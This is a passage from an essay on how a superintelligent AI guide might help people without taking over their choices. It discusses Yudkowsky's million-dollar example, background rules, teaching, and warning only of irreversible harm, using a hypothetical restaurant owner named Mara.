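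He illustrates the first danger with a powerful AI that wants you to make at least $1,000,000. It foresees that you will make $999,750 on your own, so it hands you $250 and leaves. By one way of counting, you earned 99.975% of the money. But if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the whole million. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you a flat $1,000,000 whatever you are going to do:

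| What you earn yourself | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but your work still has its full effect on the total, whereas under the top-up policy it makes no difference. Your effort does matter at the moment you start work, because the AI has handed over the $250 and gone, and you will be poor if you don't work. But the AI has already allowed for whatever you will do.

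Yudkowsky concludes that the best help he can think of is a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. As with gravity, people would know that the rules don't adapt to individuals, so they wouldn't pray for exceptions. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagines a superintelligence that sets up such rules, fades into the background and vanishes when people no longer need it.

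For example, the guide might arrange that business owners never lose their homes when their businesses fail. Mara would know this in advance and could plan for it. She would still lose her savings if the restaurant closed, and keeping it open by running it well would still be her own success.

A commenter on *Free to Optimize* objected that the improvements people want may be too complicated to state as simple rules. A rule about homes is easy to make, but a rule against ruinous mistakes would require someone to judge which mistakes are ruinous, and people would again be dealing with a mind they couldn't predict.

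Foresight creates a further difficulty, because the guide knows what each person will do under a new rule, while a human legislator doesn't. When the guide picks a set of rules, it therefore also picks the lives that people will lead under them. Yudkowsky partly accepts this point. In his dialogue about the million dollars, the speaker who prefers the flat gift agrees that it would be as intrusive as the $250 if the AI had chosen the amount to make you end up with exactly $1,999,750. So the guide's aim matters as well as its actions. A rule about homes is background help if the guide adopts it because people in general do better under it, but steering if the guide adopts it to keep Mara in nursing.

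The guide would also have to decide whether to offer people dangerous things that they couldn't get without it. Suppose it knows how to change Mara's brain so that she never feels anxious again. It could refuse to tell her the method but leave her free to work it out herself, in the hope that anyone who learned enough neuroscience to do so would also learn why it was risky. This would leave her at least as free as she would be without the guide. But people often learn how to make a change before they learn how to undo it, and withholding the guide's method could drive her to a more dangerous one. A clear warning and a waiting period might protect her better.

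### Teaching, and warning only of lasting harm

One reader of the earring story said her crucial question would be whether the earring helped the wearer's own judgement grow. A guide could aim for that by teaching Mara to read a restaurant's accounts instead of telling her when this one will close. She would never become as good as the guide, but she might become good enough to run a business without it.

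The Norwegian trial suggests that such a guide would have to hold back some answers, since the inexperienced doctors who found more polyps with the AI's markers on the screen didn't keep the improvement. Budzyń and colleagues mention cognitive forcing, techniques that make people think a case through before they rely on a machine. Mara could write down her forecast for the restaurant before the guide revealed its own and explained the difference. If she did better a year later on cases where it didn't help her, the guide would have taught her something.

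But teaching is slow, and some mistakes leave no time to learn from them. So the guide might stay silent except when Mara was about to do herself irreversible harm. "Irreversible" needs a narrow meaning here, because in one sense everything is irreversible, including the three years she would spend on the restaurant. A workable test is whether the harm would prevent her from starting again. Death, addiction and serious brain damage would meet it. Losing her savings probably wouldn't at thirty, but it might at sixty.

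A younger Mara would then hear nothing about the restaurant unless she asked. That is a real drawback, since one sentence from the guide could protect her savings, and most people would think badly of a friend who kept that warning to himself. She could avoid losing the money by asking the guide how long the restaurant would last, and then decide about the lease, the menu and the staff herself.

Even a nearly silent guide would influence Mara. If she knew that it always warned her of irreversible harm, she would take its silence to mean that none was coming, and she might drive faster or skip a medical check-up. The guide would have to consider those reactions before deciding to say nothing. Mara would also gradually stop looking out for the dangers she trusted it to mention.
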